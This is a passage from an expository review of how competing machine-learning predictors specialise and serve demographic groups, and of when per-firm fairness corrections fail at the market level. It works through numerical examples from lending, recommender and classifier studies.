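Even the division with the lowest total risk can be bad for a small group, because each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose two groups of 49.5% need the predictions 0 and 4, and a group of 1% needs 10. With two learners, total risk is lowest when the large groups use different learners and the small group shares one with the group that needs 4. That learner predicts 4.12, which leaves the small group with a risk of about 35. Giving the small group its own learner would cut its risk to zero but raise total risk more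 than tenfold.

Adding learners generally lowers total risk. Dean and colleagues analyse a learner that splits into two identical copies, each with half of its users. If the original model wasn't the best possible for every group it served, the new market is unstable, and a small disturbance moves it to a state with lower total risk. They also simulated repeated splits with 50 groups, going from 2 learners to one for each group. Total risk fell as learners joined, but some groups' risk rose.

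Predictions can become less accurate for a group after a split if the single learner happened to suit it. Suppose three equal groups need the predictions −1, 0 and 1. A single learner predicts 0, which is perfect for the middle group. After a split, one learner might serve the group at −1 while the other serves the remaining two and predicts 0.5. Total risk falls from 0.67 to 0.17, but the middle group's risk rises from 0 to 0.25.

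### Learners that know only their own followers

Total risk counts each learner's errors only on the people who use it, so it can be low even if every learner would predict badly for everyone else. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* instead measures each learner's risk on the whole population. In its model, a user follows a fixed preference, such as brand loyalty, with probability τ and otherwise chooses the learner with the smallest loss for them.

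When τ is at least one half, a learner's error on the whole population can be arbitrarily large even though a single model would serve everyone well. This result, mentioned earlier, is the overspecialisation theorem.

In a simplified example of how this can happen, each learner predicts a number y by multiplying a feature x by a weight. Half of the people, group A, have x = 0.1 and y = −0.1. The other half, group B, have x = 10 and y = 10. A weight of 1 is exactly right for B and off by only 0.2 for A, so its average squared error on the whole population is 0.02. But if group A prefers learner 1 and group B prefers learner 2, learner 1 ends up with data from group A only and settles on a weight of −1, which is exactly right for A. For group B it would predict −10 instead of 10, so its average squared error on the whole population is 200. A larger x for group B would increase this error.

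Learner 1 never learns this, because members of group B go to learner 2 whether they choose by habit or by accuracy. As in the seed-data example, the group gets good predictions from one learner, and the harm is that the other can't compete for it.

If at least half of choices follow habit (τ ≥ 1/2), a learner always gets at least as many records from its own followers as any rival can get from them. Each learner therefore settles on the best model for its followers, whatever model it started with. The theorem doesn't cover τ below one half, where there may be several possible outcomes and the starting models help determine which one the market reaches.

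In simulations with τ at 0.3, the large gaps already described for the Alabama census data also appeared with film ratings and Amazon reviews. The pattern also appeared when small neural networks replaced the simpler models on the census data. These runs didn't include the paper's proposed remedy, which lets learners copy their rivals' predictions.

None of the simulations tests for specialisation by sex or race. The film and census simulations grouped users by similar features, and in the Amazon data all reviews of one product category had the same preferred learner.

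### One predictor for everyone

A small group faces a different risk if all the services use the same predictor. The earliest work on this problem, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), studied a single learner whose users can leave. As Dean and colleagues describe it, a learner that minimises its average error can be accurate overall but inaccurate for a minority, whose members then leave.

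Suppose 90% of a service's users need the prediction 0 and 10% need the prediction 1. The service predicts the average, 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01 for the majority and 0.81 for the minority. If each group loses a share of its users equal to half its error, the minority loses about 40% of its users and falls to 6.2% of the total. The service retrains and predicts 0.062, which is less accurate for the minority, and the minority falls to 3.6% in the next round. Eventually almost no minority users remain, and the service's average error is very low.

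A competitor could serve this minority by attracting the people who leave and learning from their data. Dean and colleagues argue that, for this reason, small groups can do better with several learners than with one.

But competing firms may also all choose the majority's predictor. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, describe platforms that each pick a model from a shared pool of finished models rather than training one on their users' data, much as many companies license a model from the same developer. Users go to the platform whose model scores highest for their group, and divide evenly between tied platforms. A platform's payoff is the share of users it wins in each group, multiplied by its score for that group.

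They look for equilibria, in which no platform could gain by changing its model while the others keep theirs. Suppose there are two platforms and two models:

| Group | Score of the shared model | Score of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (80%) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Minority (20%) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If both platforms use the shared model, each wins half of every group and receives (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) / 2, or 0.38. A platform that switched to the alternative would win the whole minority but lose the whole majority, and receive 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Neither platform switches, so the minority gets a score of 0.6 even though both platforms could use a model that scores 0.8 for it.

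Wei and colleagues offer a formula for how large the majority must be for this to happen:

1 − 1 / (1 + 2Γ/ρ)

Here ρ is the shared model's smallest lead over any other model for the majority, and Γ is the largest difference between the shared model and any other model for the minority. In the example, ρ is 0.1 and Γ is 0.2, so the threshold is 80%, which the majority just meets.

However, the formula isn't reliable. It omits the number of platforms, which can change the answer. If five platforms used the shared model, each would receive 0.76 / 5, or 0.152. A platform that switched to serve the minority would receive 0.16, so one would switch, even though the majority still meets the threshold. The formula also fails for one of the paper's own examples, which has two groups of equal size. The threshold there is 18%, but the two platforms choose different models. The proof underestimates how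 much a platform gains by winning a whole minority that it previously shared. Comparing the payoffs directly, as in the example above, is safer. For two platforms, this comparison shows that the shared model is an equilibrium whenever the majority is at least 56% of the population.

A better model can also end specialisation. In another of Wei and colleagues' examples, two platforms serve two equal groups with different models, and the groups receive scores of 0.90 and 0.80. Then a third model becomes available, which scores 0.91 for the first group and 0.77 for the second. Both platforms adopt it. The first group gains 0.01 and the second loses 0.03, although the model that was better for the second group is still available.

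Sometimes there is no stable outcome. Wei and colleagues describe an example with three equal groups and three models. Each model is best for one group, second best for another and worst for the third. Two platforms each choose a model, but whatever they choose, one of them would gain by switching, so they keep changing models. As they do, each group in turn can get only its second-best model.

They found both kinds of outcome in simulations with image generators. They adapted one generator into five versions that favoured different subjects, such as cats and dogs or ships and trucks, and invented six groups of users with different tastes. With three platforms, adding a version with distinct strengths made the market more diverse, while adding a strong version that resembled the existing leader made it more uniform. With all five versions available, adding platforms made the market more diverse.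 The groups are defined by their taste in pictures, so the simulations support the theory of how platforms choose models but give no direct evidence about accuracy by sex or race.

### What decides between specialists and a shared predictor

The two lines of theory reach different outcomes partly because they make different assumptions about firms. In the markets of Ginart and Dean, each firm trains its own model on its own users, so a small difference between models can grow. In the market of Wei and colleagues, a model is equally good whichever firm uses it, and all firms can pick the same one. Review sites that retrain on their own reviews are closer to the first kind of market, while services that all license one company's model and don't retrain it are closer to the second.

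When firms choose from a shared pool, whether one gains by specialising in a small group depends on the group's size and the number of firms. If N firms share the whole population, each receives about 1/N of it. If the models' scores are similar, serving only a group with share p becomes more attractive when p is larger than 1/N. There must therefore be more than about ten firms before one gains by specialising in a group that makes up 10% of the population. For a group of 1.2%, like the smallest racial group in the California simulation, there would have to be more than eighty. These numbers would change if the firms differed in reputation or price.

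When firms learn from their users, whether a small group is left out depends more on how much the groups' needs conflict. If one model is best for every group, a small group loses nothing by sharing it. If the needs conflict and there are fewer firms than groups, some groups must share a model, and it will be closest to what the larger group needs.

Whether the small group gets accurate predictions also depends on where its dissatisfied members go. If they stop using such services, no firm receives their records, so no model improves for them. If they instead move to the same rival, their records can make its model much more accurate for them, even if it was only slightly better at first.

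## What accuracy do the users in each group receive?

How well a market serves a group depends on how accurate the predictors are for that group and which ones its members choose. For example, a predictor that is often wrong about women does them little harm if they use a different one. The accuracy offered to a group is the average of all the predictors' accuracies for that group, which is what members would get by choosing at random. The accuracy received is the share of members who get a correct prediction from the predictor they chose. Most evidence on the difference comes from theory and simulation, but a few surveys and experiments examine how well people judge AI systems.

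### A formula for accuracy received

Kwon and colleagues derive accuracy received from a single quantity, Z, the share of predictors that are right about a given user. If two of four predictors are right, Z is 0.5. Under the softmax rule, the user's chance of getting a correct prediction is

Z·e^α / (Z·e^α + 1 − Z)

The average of this chance over everyone is the accuracy received by the population, and the average over the members of a group is the accuracy received by that group. At α = 0 the formula reduces to Z, so users receive exactly what the market offers. At any higher α they receive at least as much. With four predictors and α = 2, the chances are:

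| Predictors that are right about the user | Chance of a correct prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One | 71% |
| Two | 88% |
| Three | 96% |
| All four | 100% |

The first correct predictor helps a user far more than the fourth does. Suppose users choose among four predictors, each right for 75% of people. If all four are right about the same people, users receive 75% accuracy. If exactly three are right about each person, users receive 96%.

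### One market, different results for men and women

Suppose one predictor is right for 90% of men and 60% of women, another is right for 60% of men and 90% of women, and their errors are independent. Both are then right for 54% of men, exactly one is right for 42%, and neither is right for 4%. At α = 2, men for whom only one predictor is right choose it 88% of the time, so men receive 91% accuracy. Women also receive 91%, although the average accuracy offered to each sex is only 75%.

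Two unspecialised predictors that are each right for 75% of each sex would give users 89% accuracy if their errors were independent, but only 75% if their errors were identical. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from the predictors making different mistakes, and specialisation by sex adds only two more percentage points.

Real predictors often make the same mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average correlation of 0.46 between the errors of 15 language models on a mixed set of questions. With that correlation, two predictors that are each right for 75% of people would give users 83% accuracy at α = 2. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.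 More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

The equal result for men and women also depends on both sexes choosing equally well. If women can't tell which predictor suits them (α = 0), they receive 75% while men still receive 91%, from the same two predictors. Depending on how women choose, they could receive anything from 60% to 96%:

| How women choose | Accuracy they receive |
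|---|---|
| Always a correct predictor, if there is one | 96% |
| With user selectivity of 2 | 91% |
| All use the predictor that is better for women | 90% |
| At random | 75% |
| All use the predictor that is better for men | 60% |

The middle row is a segmented market. Women would get 90% accuracy there just by knowing which service is better for women, so they don't need to judge individual predictions.

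Men and women can also receive different accuracy when they behave in the same way. Suppose everyone starts with the predictor that is better for men, half of each sex never switch, and the rest choose with α = 2. Men then receive about 90% accuracy and women about 75%. Staying with the starting predictor barely lowers men's accuracy, because it is already the better one for them.

A single predictor serving everybody would have all the data, so it might be more accurate than the specialists' average of 75%. If it were right for 85% of each sex, users choosing between the two specialists would have to pick the right one at least 74% of the time when only one was right to do better, which corresponds to an α of about 1.

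Accuracy received, like ordinary accuracy, can hide differences between income classes. In the earlier example, one predictor was right for 98% of low earners but only 30% of high earners, and its rival was right for 80% of each. If their errors are independent and α is 2, women receive 95% and men 92%, but high earners of either sex receive only 79%. High earners would receive 80% if the rival were the only service, because some of them choose the first predictor when it is wrong about them.

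### Better predictors can leave users worse off

Kwon and colleagues tested what happens when competing predictors can buy data. In each of 10,000 rounds, a predictor that is uncertain about a user can offer a discount in return for the user's record. A user who gets offers accepts one at random, regardless of the predictors' accuracy, and a user who gets none chooses by the softmax rule. Each of the 18 predictors could buy up to 0, 100, 200 or 400 records, depending on the budget. At the largest budget, they could together buy up to 7,200 of the 10,000 records.

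The researchers then tested the predictors on new people without any purchases, so the results for accuracy received assume that users choose by accuracy alone. They ran the experiment on seven datasets. Examples of the results are:

| Measure | Dataset and α | No purchases | Up to 200 each | Up to 400 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy offered | Postures, α = 4 | 40.5% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy received | Insurance, α = 2 | 87.5% | 86.7% | 81.4% |
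| Disagreement between predictors | Adult, α = 4 | 0.371 | 0.270 | 0.187 |

Purchases raised the accuracy offered on all seven datasets but lowered the accuracy received in most settings. Accuracy received rose slightly only on two image datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, at α = 1. The main pattern also held when there were 9 or 12 predictors, when half of the predictors had smaller budgets, and when predictors followed different rules about when to buy.

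This happens because purchases make the predictors more alike. A predictor that buys records gets data on people who might not otherwise have chosen it, so it improves on the cases it used to get wrong. But as the predictors converge, there are more people whom all 18 get wrong, and choosing carefully can't help these people. In the example with men and women, replacing the two specialists with two identical predictors that are right for 80% of people would raise the accuracy offered from 75% to 80%, but lower the accuracy received from 91% to 80%.

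The random labels in these experiments make the benefit of variety harder to interpret. Insurance has only two classes, so if each of the random labels (30% of the total) was equally likely to be either one, a predictor that always gave the original label would be 85% accurate. Users in the market without purchases received 87.5% accuracy, so at least 2.5% of them must have chosen a predictor that matched a changed label. These users benefited if the random labels represent personal tastes that the features don't reveal, but if the labels represent recording errors, the experiments overstate the benefit of variety.

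The study reports the accuracy users receive across the whole population, not for men and women separately. Its results support the general claim that variety among predictors can matter more to users than average accuracy, but they don't show whether men or women would lose more accuracy if the predictors became alike.

### Too few or too many predictors

Adding predictors gives users more choice but leaves each predictor with less data. Ginart and colleagues measured the net effect by averaging the accuracy users received over every round of a competition, including the early ones, when predictors had little data. With nearest-neighbour models on Postures, users received higher average accuracy with 16 predictors than with fewer or more. The competition lasted 2,000 rounds, so the 16 predictors won an average of 125 records each.

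The best number of predictors depends on how well users choose. When α was very high, the accuracy users received only rose as predictors were added, and when α was close to zero, it only fell. In the simulations with returning users and competing recommenders, there could also be too few or too many competitors.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that a single predictor with all the data is right for 85% of people, that accuracy falls as more predictors share the data, and that their errors are independent:

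| Number of predictors | Accuracy of each, and accuracy received at α = 0 | Accuracy received at α = 1 | Accuracy received at α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | 78% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 68% | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| 64 | 58% | 79% | Over 99.9% |

Users who choose at random are best off with one good predictor, while those who nearly always find a correct predictor are best off with many, even if each is poor. At α = 1, users are better off with four predictors than with one, sixteen or sixty-four.

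Ginart and colleagues prove that, for tasks with two labels, there is a middle range of α in which the best number of predictors is greater than one but finite. The proof assumes that the predictors start out only slightly better than guessing and that their errors are not too strongly correlated. It also assumes that more data helps on average but with diminishing returns, so that halving a predictor's data reduces its accuracy only slightly.

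They don't report the best number of predictors for each demographic group, and it could well differ. In a competition with 2,000 users, a group that makes up 10% of them supplies only about 200 records. If 16 predictors shared these evenly, each would have 12 or 13 records from the group. Specialisation can partly solve this by concentrating a small group's records in one predictor, if the group's members can find it.

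### When firms compete for market share

In the simulations so far, firms retrain on the data they win. Other researchers have studied firms that know the population and choose the predictions that will win them the most users.

*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three firms and users who always choose a correct predictor if there is one. The firms have no information about individual users, but know that 60% have label 1 and 40% have label 0. Two firms predict 1 for everyone. The third predicts 0 because this gets it 40% of the market, whereas it would get only a third by also predicting 1. Every user can then find a correct prediction, although the best single predictor would be wrong for 40% of them.

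Now suppose the firms learn a feature that divides users into two types of equal size. Label 1 applies to 40% of the first type and 80% of the second. The best single predictor is now wrong for only 30% of users. But all three firms predict 1 for the second type, because each wins a third of the whole type that way and would win only 20% of it by switching to serve the remaining users. Those remaining users have no correct predictor to choose, so the error rate across all users rises from zero to 10%.

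With two labels, their general rule is that a firm will serve people with the rarer label only if they make up more than 1/m of those with the same features, where m is the number of firms. We can apply this rule to Adult, where about 11% of women and 30% of men are high earners. If firms could see only a person's sex, users would receive:

| Number of firms | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 89% | 70% |
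| 4 to 9 | 89% | 100% |
| 10 or more | 100% | 100% |

With four to nine firms, every high-earning man can find a service that labels him correctly, but no high-earning woman can. High earners are too rare among women to be worth serving, even though the firms have no preference between the sexes. Real services would use more features than sex, but the same rule would apply to each combination of features, so qualified people whose features are shared mostly by unqualified people could still be left out.

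Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated competition between image classifiers, using features from five standard neural networks. Better features again sometimes led to more errors for users, even though the firms used simple linear models and users sometimes chose badly. This supports the mechanism, but the simulation represented users with images of things like aeroplanes and cats, not data about people.

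In *A Market for Accuracy*, Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) find larger benefits from competition. In their simulations, all firms start with the same model, trained to be as accurate as possible. The firms then take turns retraining, giving more weight to people for whom fewer rivals predict correctly. Einav and Rosenfeld measure users' welfare as the share of people for whom at least one firm is right, which is the accuracy users would receive if they always chose a firm that was right whenever there was one.

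On Adult, this share rose by 17% with two firms and by 23% with six, relative to its starting level. On two datasets from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, it rose by between 28% and 64%. Most of the gains came within one or two rounds of retraining.

This measure is generous because it assumes that users choose perfectly. Two services could score 100% if one labelled everyone a high earner and the other labelled everyone a low earner, because each user would pick the service that was right about them. Those users would receive 88% accuracy at α = 2, and only 50% if they chose at random. Einav and Rosenfeld's results show that the measure can depart widely from the quality of the predictors. With two firms on one of the COMPAS datasets, welfare reached 100% when the models used only two features, but 84% when they used all of them. Einav and Rosenfeld acknowledge that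 the benefits depend on users making well-informed decisions and on firms revealing information about their models, which real firms may not want to do.

### Can people find the predictor that suits them?

Even software has difficulty predicting from a question which language model will answer it correctly. On Chen's mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% correctly, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have raised this to 96.7%. Chen tested four automatic routers, which read a question and pick a model to answer it. The best router achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from none, and two did worse than always using the best single model.

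People have some advantages over these routers, since they can compare answers and often learn later whether a recommendation was good. But in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants accepted 58% and 54% of an AI system's wrong answers when they saw two common kinds of explanation, one of which was the model's reasoning. Another kind of explanation helped them accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones, so how selective users are may depend on how a service presents its predictions.

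The example in which men choose well and women choose at random is hypothetical, and the interviews reported in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) give no evidence that women generally choose worse than men. Interviewees of different genders had similar concerns about ChatGPT's accuracy, and their ability to notice errors seemed to depend mainly on how familiar they were with the topic. A demographic group could therefore be at a disadvantage in a market where its members know less about the subject.

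### When specialists help a small group

The best case for specialisation is a small group that a general service treats badly. McKinnie and Canel (2025), in *Fairness for niche users and providers*, simulated such a group with film ratings from 6,040 people. The group consisted of the 1.47% whose favourite genre was horror. Everyone started with a general recommender, and after a warm-up period, dissatisfied users could switch to one that specialised in horror. The researchers scored each list of recommendations by how closely it matched the user's tastes in genres:

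| | Average score for horror fans | Average score for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| General recommender only | 0.246 | 0.413 |
| Users can switch | 0.501 to 0.525 | 0.417 to 0.423 |

Letting users choose a recommender doubled the score for horror fans without lowering other users' scores. The horror fans who switched never went back. The simulation assumes that a suitable specialist already exists, but the theory of market share suggests that firms may not find a group of 1.47% worth serving. A list also scores higher if it matches the user's favourite genre, which a horror recommender's list does almost by definition for horror fans. McKinnie and Canel describe their results as somewhat preliminary.

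The ranges in the table cover four rules about what happens to users' data when they switch. The old service either keeps or deletes the data, and the new service either receives a copy or doesn't. The choice of rule made little difference to users. Horror fans did slightly better when their data stayed behind, though the researchers didn't test whether such small differences were significant. Lock-in could still harm real users by deterring them from switching. The simulation leaves out this effect because its users decide whether to switch based only on the quality of the recommendations.

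### People who can't easily leave

Real users may hesitate more to switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) notes that people who change AI providers usually can't take their chat history and personalised settings with them, although it concludes that users can overcome such barriers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of AI assistants and found that 82.4% used at least two. The researchers consider the barriers to switching negligible, but they recruited mainly from online technology communities, where people are probably more willing than most to try something new.

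Habit seemed to matter even in this sample. ChatGPT users who had started with it rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had switched from a competitor. The researchers attribute this to habit and default choices, but the two groups may also have had different needs. If habit does keep people with their first service, specialisation poses the greatest risk to groups that the default service doesn't suit.

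Specialisation helps only people who can choose their predictor. Defendants can't, so they wouldn't receive the welfare gains that Einav and Rosenfeld found on the COMPAS data. In one of those simulations, the most popular of three firms won 36% of the market because it was the only one to predict correctly for 28.5% of defendants. Its model was right for fewer than half of all defendants, so a court that used it for everyone would make more mistakes than it would by tossing a coin.

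## If each classifier is fair on its own, is the market fair?

Loan applicants can't tell in advance which lender's predictor will be right about them, but they can apply to several lenders and need only one to approve them. Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) prove in *Fairness under Competition* that every lender in such a market can satisfy equal opportunity while deserving people in one group are still less likely to get a loan than deserving people in another. They also show that correcting each lender's predictor for fairness can make the market less fair. They support this with theory and simulations on real loan records. The predictors don't learn from the borrowers their lenders win, so the feedback loop behind specialisation doesn't cause these gaps.

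### Getting at least one offer

In the lending example, a deserving person is someone who would repay. A lender's miss rate, β, is the share of deserving people it refuses, and equal opportunity requires each lender to have the same miss rate in every group. The market-level version, which Gradwohl and colleagues call equal opportunity under competition, requires that deserving people in each group are equally likely to get at least one offer. With younger and older applicants as the two groups, the market gap is

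|P(at least one offer | deserving, younger) − P(at least one offer | deserving, older)|

Like equal opportunity for a single lender, this measure ignores people who would default, so it differs from a gap in accuracy. It also depends on whether the lenders refuse the same people who would repay, which we can't tell from any single lender's accuracy.

The chance of at least one offer is Einav and Rosenfeld's measure of welfare, applied only to deserving people. Its assumption that people choose perfectly is reasonable for those who apply to every lender, because they can see which lenders made them an offer.

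### Fair lenders that make the same mistakes

Suppose two lenders each refuse 20% of deserving applicants in both age groups, so both satisfy equal opportunity. Younger applicants have short credit histories, and both lenders buy their predictions about them from the same outside company. For older applicants, each lender uses its own model, and the two models' errors are independent. Among 1,000 deserving applicants in each group, the outcomes are:

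| | Younger (same model) | Older (independent models) |
|---|---|---|
| Offers from both lenders | 800 | 640 |
| Offer from the first lender only | 0 | 160 |
| Offer from the second lender only | 0 | 160 |
| No offer | 200 | 40 |

Each lender makes offers to 800 of the 1,000 people in each group, so an audit of either one would find no difference by age. But 96% of deserving older applicants get at least one offer, compared with 80% of younger ones. This is because an older person whom one lender wrongly refuses will usually get a loan from the other, while a younger person who is wrongly refused by one is refused by both.

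The general formula follows from the definition of correlation. Score a lender 1 when it misses a deserving person and 0 when it doesn't. The average score is β, and its standard deviation is σ = √(β(1 − β)). If ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' scores within a group, then

P(both miss) = β₁β₂ + ρσ₁σ₂

where the subscripts stand for the two lenders. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and the chance that both lenders miss is the product of their miss rates. Because each lender has the same miss rate in both age groups, β₁β₂ cancels when we subtract one group's result from the other's:

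market gap = σ₁σ₂ · |ρ(younger) − ρ(older)|

In the example, each σ is 0.4 and the correlations are 1 and 0, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.4 × (1 − 0), or 16 percentage points. The lenders needn't share a whole model to create a gap, since correlations of 0.5 and 0.2 would produce one of 4.8 points.

The gap can be larger still if the lenders' mistakes about older applicants never overlap. Every deserving older applicant then gets an offer, and the gap is 20 points. When both lenders serve everyone, the market gap can't exceed the lower of their miss rates, so one lender that rarely refuses deserving applicants keeps that gap small.

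### Shared mistakes without a gap

Firms that use the same data or models may well refuse the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested this on standard fairness datasets and found that sharing training data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups.

Such sharing creates a market gap only if it affects one group more than another. If both lenders used the outside company's model for everyone, 80% of deserving people in each age group would get an offer. The market gap would disappear, although younger people would gain nothing and older people would be worse off.

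Sharing an algorithm can be harmful even without a difference between groups. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one of them alone.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm has to exclude people in this way, because a single algorithm can combine all the separate ones and perform at least as well as they did, and often better. In the lending example, the outside company could build two models with independent errors for younger applicants and approve anyone whom either model accepts. If each model missed 20% of deserving younger applicants, 96% of them would get an offer, the same as among older applicants.

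But the combined model would also approve more people who go on to default. If each model approves 10% of defaulters, independently of the other, the combination approves 19%. Lenders might therefore refuse to use it, even though it would close the gap.

### Does another lender help?

When lenders share a model for one group but use independent models for another, more competition can widen the gap between the groups. If each of n lenders misses a share β of deserving applicants, the gap in their chance of getting at least one offer is β − βⁿ. At a 20% miss rate, it grows from 16 points with two lenders to 19.2 points with three. The third lender raises the chance for deserving older applicants from 96% to 99.2%, while deserving younger applicants, who are judged by the shared model, stay at 80%.

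*Systemic Fairness* (2023), an earlier simulation of lending, reached a more hopeful result. It measured the gap between how often lenders recognised good borrowers in a protected group and how often they did so among everyone else. Adding a second firm made the market-wide gap smaller than it would have been with either firm operating alone.

The two results are compatible because they start from different markets. Suppose a single lender misses 40% of deserving younger applicants and 20% of deserving older ones, a gap of 20 points. If a second lender has the same miss rates and independent errors, 16% of the deserving younger applicants and 4% of the older ones get no offer, so the gap falls to 12 points. If the lenders instead share a model for younger applicants only, 40% of the deserving younger applicants and 4% of the older ones get no offer, so the gap rises to 36 points.

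Even when lenders' errors are independent, whether a second lender narrows the gap depends on how we measure it. In the example where the gap falls to 12 points, deserving younger people start out twice as likely to get no offer as deserving older people, and end up four times as likely. The gap in percentage points shrinks only if the two groups' miss rates add up to less than 100%. If strict lenders each miss 80% of deserving younger people and 60% of deserving older people, adding a second independent lender widens the gap from 20 points to 28.

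*Fairness Under Composition* (2018) asked whether a student's chance of admission to at least one of several colleges is fair if every college uses a fair classifier. It found that this holds in some cases but not in general. *Systemic Fairness* measured fairness across a market of lenders. Both papers came before the one by Gradwohl and colleagues, who say that they introduce the study of fairness with competing firms. Their paper adds formulas for the size of the gap and the finding that corrections can backfire.

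### When two offers are better than one

So far, a second offer has been worth nothing to someone who already has one. In practice, a borrower with two offers can pick the lower interest rate or use one to bargain with the other lender. Gradwohl and colleagues extend the model by giving one offer a value of 1 and two offers a value of k. The market gap in average value is then

σ₁σ₂ · |(k − 2)(ρ(younger) − ρ(older))|

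A shared model gives younger people both offers or neither, while independent models leave many older people with exactly one. In the original example, the average values for deserving applicants are:

| Value of two offers (k) | Younger (same model) | Older (independent models) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.24 |

The group that does worse on average changes when k passes 2, meaning that two offers are worth more than twice as much as one. This could happen if a lone lender charges nearly as much as the borrower is willing to pay, and a second lender forces the price down. Younger people would then do better on average, although they would still be five times as likely to get no loan.

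### Lenders that reach different people

Even if the lenders' errors are independent in both groups, a market gap can also arise when one group has access to fewer lenders. For example, one lender might operate only through branches in areas where few younger people live. Someone served by two lenders with 20% miss rates has a 96% chance of getting at least one offer, while someone served by only one has an 80% chance.

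Suppose both lenders serve 90% of older people but only 40% of younger people, and exactly one lender serves everyone else. The chance of an offer for deserving people is then 94.4% in the older group (0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 80%) and 86.4% in the younger group (0.4 × 96% + 0.6 × 80%). When the lenders have the same miss rate, the general formula is

market gap = β(1 − β) · |share of younger served by both − share of older served by both|

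Here that is 0.16 × 0.5, or 8 points. The gap can be larger if the lenders have different miss rates. If younger people can use only a lender that misses 30% of deserving applicants, while older people can also use one that misses 10%, a deserving applicant has a 70% chance of an offer if younger and a 97% chance if older.

The formula assumes that at least one lender serves each person. People whom neither lender serves get no offer, so the true gap would be larger if they were mostly young. The same calculation applies if many younger people apply to only one lender, even though both lenders would consider everyone.

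### How correcting each lender can make the market unfair

A market can be fair even if none of its lenders is, because specialists can make up for each other's mistakes, as the predictor specialising in men and the one specialising in women did. Correcting one lender without considering the others can therefore make the market unfair.

Gradwohl and colleagues study a correction that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed, which changes a predictor's decisions without retraining it. The correction uses only the original decision and the person's group. It equalises miss rates by randomly approving some people the predictor refused, or randomly refusing some it approved.

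In one of the paper's examples, the market is fair although neither of its two lenders is. Each lender misses 10% of deserving younger applicants and 20% of deserving older ones. The two make identical errors about younger applicants, but their errors about older applicants have a correlation of 0.375. The chance that both miss a deserving older applicant is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.16, or 10%, the same as for younger applicants.

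To bring the older group's miss rate down to 10%, each lender approves a random half of the older applicants it would have refused. If the lenders do this independently, the share of deserving older people whom both refuse falls from 10% to 2.5%:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Each lender's miss rate before correction | 10% | 20% |
| At least one offer before correction | 90% | 90% |
| Each lender's miss rate after correction | 10% | 10% |
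| At least one offer after correction | 90% | 97.5% |

Both lenders now satisfy equal opportunity, but the market has a gap of 7.5 points between the groups. The correction doesn't make any deserving applicant less likely to get a loan, so the gap is a weak argument against it unless equality between the groups matters more than how many deserving people get loans.

In another of their examples, the first lender serves everyone. It approves all deserving younger applicants but rejects, say, 20% of deserving older ones. The second lender serves only older people and approves all the deserving ones, so every deserving person in the market can get a loan.

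A regulator then requires the first lender to equalise its miss rates. The lender can't tell which of the older applicants it refused are deserving, so it could bring their miss rate to zero only by approving all of them. If most of them would default, the cheapest solution is to refuse a random 20% of the younger applicants it used to approve. Deserving older people can still go to the second lender, but deserving younger people have no alternative, so their chance of a loan falls from 100% to 80%. The correction equalises the first lender's miss rates by denying loans to deserving younger people, and it helps no older applicants.

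### The Lending Club experiments

To find out how often corrections backfire, Gradwohl and colleagues analyzed records of roughly 890,000 loans made between 2007 and 2015 through Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They used simple models that took features such as the loan's size, its interest rate and the borrower's income, and predicted whether the loan would be fully repaid. The public data include no demographic information, so they used borrowers with and without a mortgage as the two groups.

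In each run, the researchers trained two predictors and measured the market gap. They then corrected the predictors with Fairlearn, an open-source package, and measured the gap again. The first three experiments had 500 runs for each size of training set. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the market gap was larger after the correction:

| Difference between the two lenders | 300 training records | 10,000 records | 100,000 records |
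|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model (logistic regression or decision tree) | 75–82% | 49–58% | 26–34% |
| Training data (short or long loans) | 76–83% | 35–44% | 13–19% |
| Both type of model and training data | 74–81% | 36–44% | 14–21% |
| One lender serves only mortgage holders | 52–60% | 5–10% | 0% |

If the correction had no systematic effect on the market gap, the gap would grow in roughly half of the runs. With 300 records, it grew in well over half of the runs in the first three experiments, so correcting the lenders usually made the market less fair. With 100,000 records, it grew in well under half. At least on these data, large lenders that correct their predictors would run less risk of widening the gap than the headline finding suggests.

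The percentages include every increase, however small. In one run that the researchers selected from the third experiment, the correction reduced the lenders' own gaps from 0.60 and 3.43 percentage points to 0.40 and 0.99. The market gap rose 21-fold, from 0.02 points to 0.44, which is still a difference of fewer than five people per thousand deserving applicants. Gradwohl and colleagues report in their slides that the gap often worsened by a large factor, but that may be a small increase in percentage points when the original gap is close to zero.

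The researchers suggest that the effect fades with larger training sets because miss rates fall towards zero, which limits how large the gap can be. The effect may not fade in other loan markets, because more records can't remove errors when the features don't determine who will repay. A predictor can also achieve a very low miss rate by approving almost everyone.

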